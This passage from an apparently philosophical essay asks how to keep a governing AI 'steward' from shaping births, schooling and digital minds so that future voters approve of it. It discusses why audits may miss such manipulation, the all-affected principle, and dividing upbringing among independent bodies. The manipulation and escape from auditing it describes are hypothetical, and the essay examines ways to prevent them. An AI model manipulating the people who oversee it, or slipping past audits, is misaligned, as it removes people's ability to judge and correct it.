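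Outside auditors could test the steward's behaviour instead, but one test wouldn't be enough. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading language models on six tasks. In bargaining and committee tasks, incentives built into the task changed how the models behaved. In an inbox-sorting task, where the prompt only stated an incentive, the incentive made little difference, as the researchers had predicted. An auditor who told a steward to imagine a reward for popularity might therefore see nothing wrong, even if a real reward would change the steward's behaviour.

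*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) breaks manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Because these are hard to measure, it recommends auditing and more democratic control as well as technical work. But democratic control depends on voters, and after a few generations the governing AI will have helped determine who those voters are and what they want.

### Who counts as affected

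Existing democracies face a version of this circle. Many people hold that everyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) attributes the appeal of this principle to its simplicity. But who is affected depends on what is decided. If a city builds family houses, it affects the children who grow up in them, but those children may never exist if it builds student flats instead. So nobody can assemble an electorate of the people actually affected until after the vote.

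Goodin makes this argument in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* and answers that the electorate should include everyone who might be affected. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading of the all-affected principle, but objects that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of setting the boundaries of electorates.

The objection is even stronger for the steward, because the people its policies might affect include every mind it could design. Somebody would have to vote on behalf of the A-people, the C-people and countless possible people who admire red buttons, and averaging their preferences would raise the dispute about weights again.

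*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) proposes weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects that person's interests. If bringing people into existence affects their interests enormously, possible people would outvote everyone now alive. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (Tännsjö) argues that we can't affect people who live several generations from now, so the principle doesn't require us to include them. That would leave the steward answerable only to the present generation and its close descendants. Goodin's answer is therefore more useful as a warning against drawing the electorate too narrowly than as a way of choosing a population policy.

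Democracies manage even though their governments help shape the voters who will later judge them. One reason may be that no government controls all births and schooling, and few stay in office long enough to benefit from the voters they helped shape.

### Leaving births and upbringing to others

A constitution could try to keep decisions about births with parents, and upbringing with families, communities and several independent institutions. The steward would still influence who is born, because it would collect taxes and build houses. But the bodies that decided what schools teach, which traits clinics may select and how often an upload may copy itself would gain nothing from the steward's popularity.

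If ten independent school boards each taught a tenth of the country's children, a board that raised its pupils' approval of the steward from 60% to 90% would raise the national figure by only 3 points. Auditors could also compare the boards and investigate if approval were much higher under one of them, though the comparison would be imperfect because families can choose where to live.

The institutions have to be independent in practice. A steward that sets their budgets and appoints their heads can get what it wants without giving orders. Ten copies of one AI model in charge of ten school boards would likely have the same faults.

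Parents have interests too, and may want affection, obedience or care in old age. *Special Agents* argues that parental authority needs a justification, because the same relationship between adults would be oppression. The case for parents here is that there are many of them, they differ from one another, and their power over a child eventually ends.

Digital minds fit this arrangement badly. The closest thing a digital mind has to a parent may be a company that makes money from the mind's labour, and such a company profits if the mind is content with little. A rule against both shaping people and profiting from their contentment would have to bar that company from designing its own workers. Communities of uploads might also compete by copying their members. A community of 1,000 that doubled every year would have more than a million members after ten years, so all the communities would need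 a common limit on copying. If the steward enforces that limit, it regains some of the control that the constitution took away.

The worst consequence of these limits is the harm that a good steward would have prevented. Suppose parents raise 100 million children and seriously neglect one in 200, while a steward in full control could reduce that to one in 2,000. Leaving upbringing to parents then means 450,000 more children suffer neglect. The steward could step in when a child falls below the floor, with an independent court deciding each case so that "neglect" doesn't come to mean any upbringing the steward dislikes. That would save many of these children, but some would suffer while the court decided, and the court would never learn of others.

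Whether division is worth this harm depends on how likely the steward is to misuse full control and how bad that would be. Suppose a steward that misused it would design all 100 million children for their approval, and division would reliably prevent this. If being designed that way is as bad as serious neglect, division is worth 450,000 neglected children once the chance of misuse exceeds 0.45%. If it is a tenth as bad, the chance has to exceed 4.5%. Someone who thinks the C-people's lives are as good as any others would not accept even one neglected child to prevent them.
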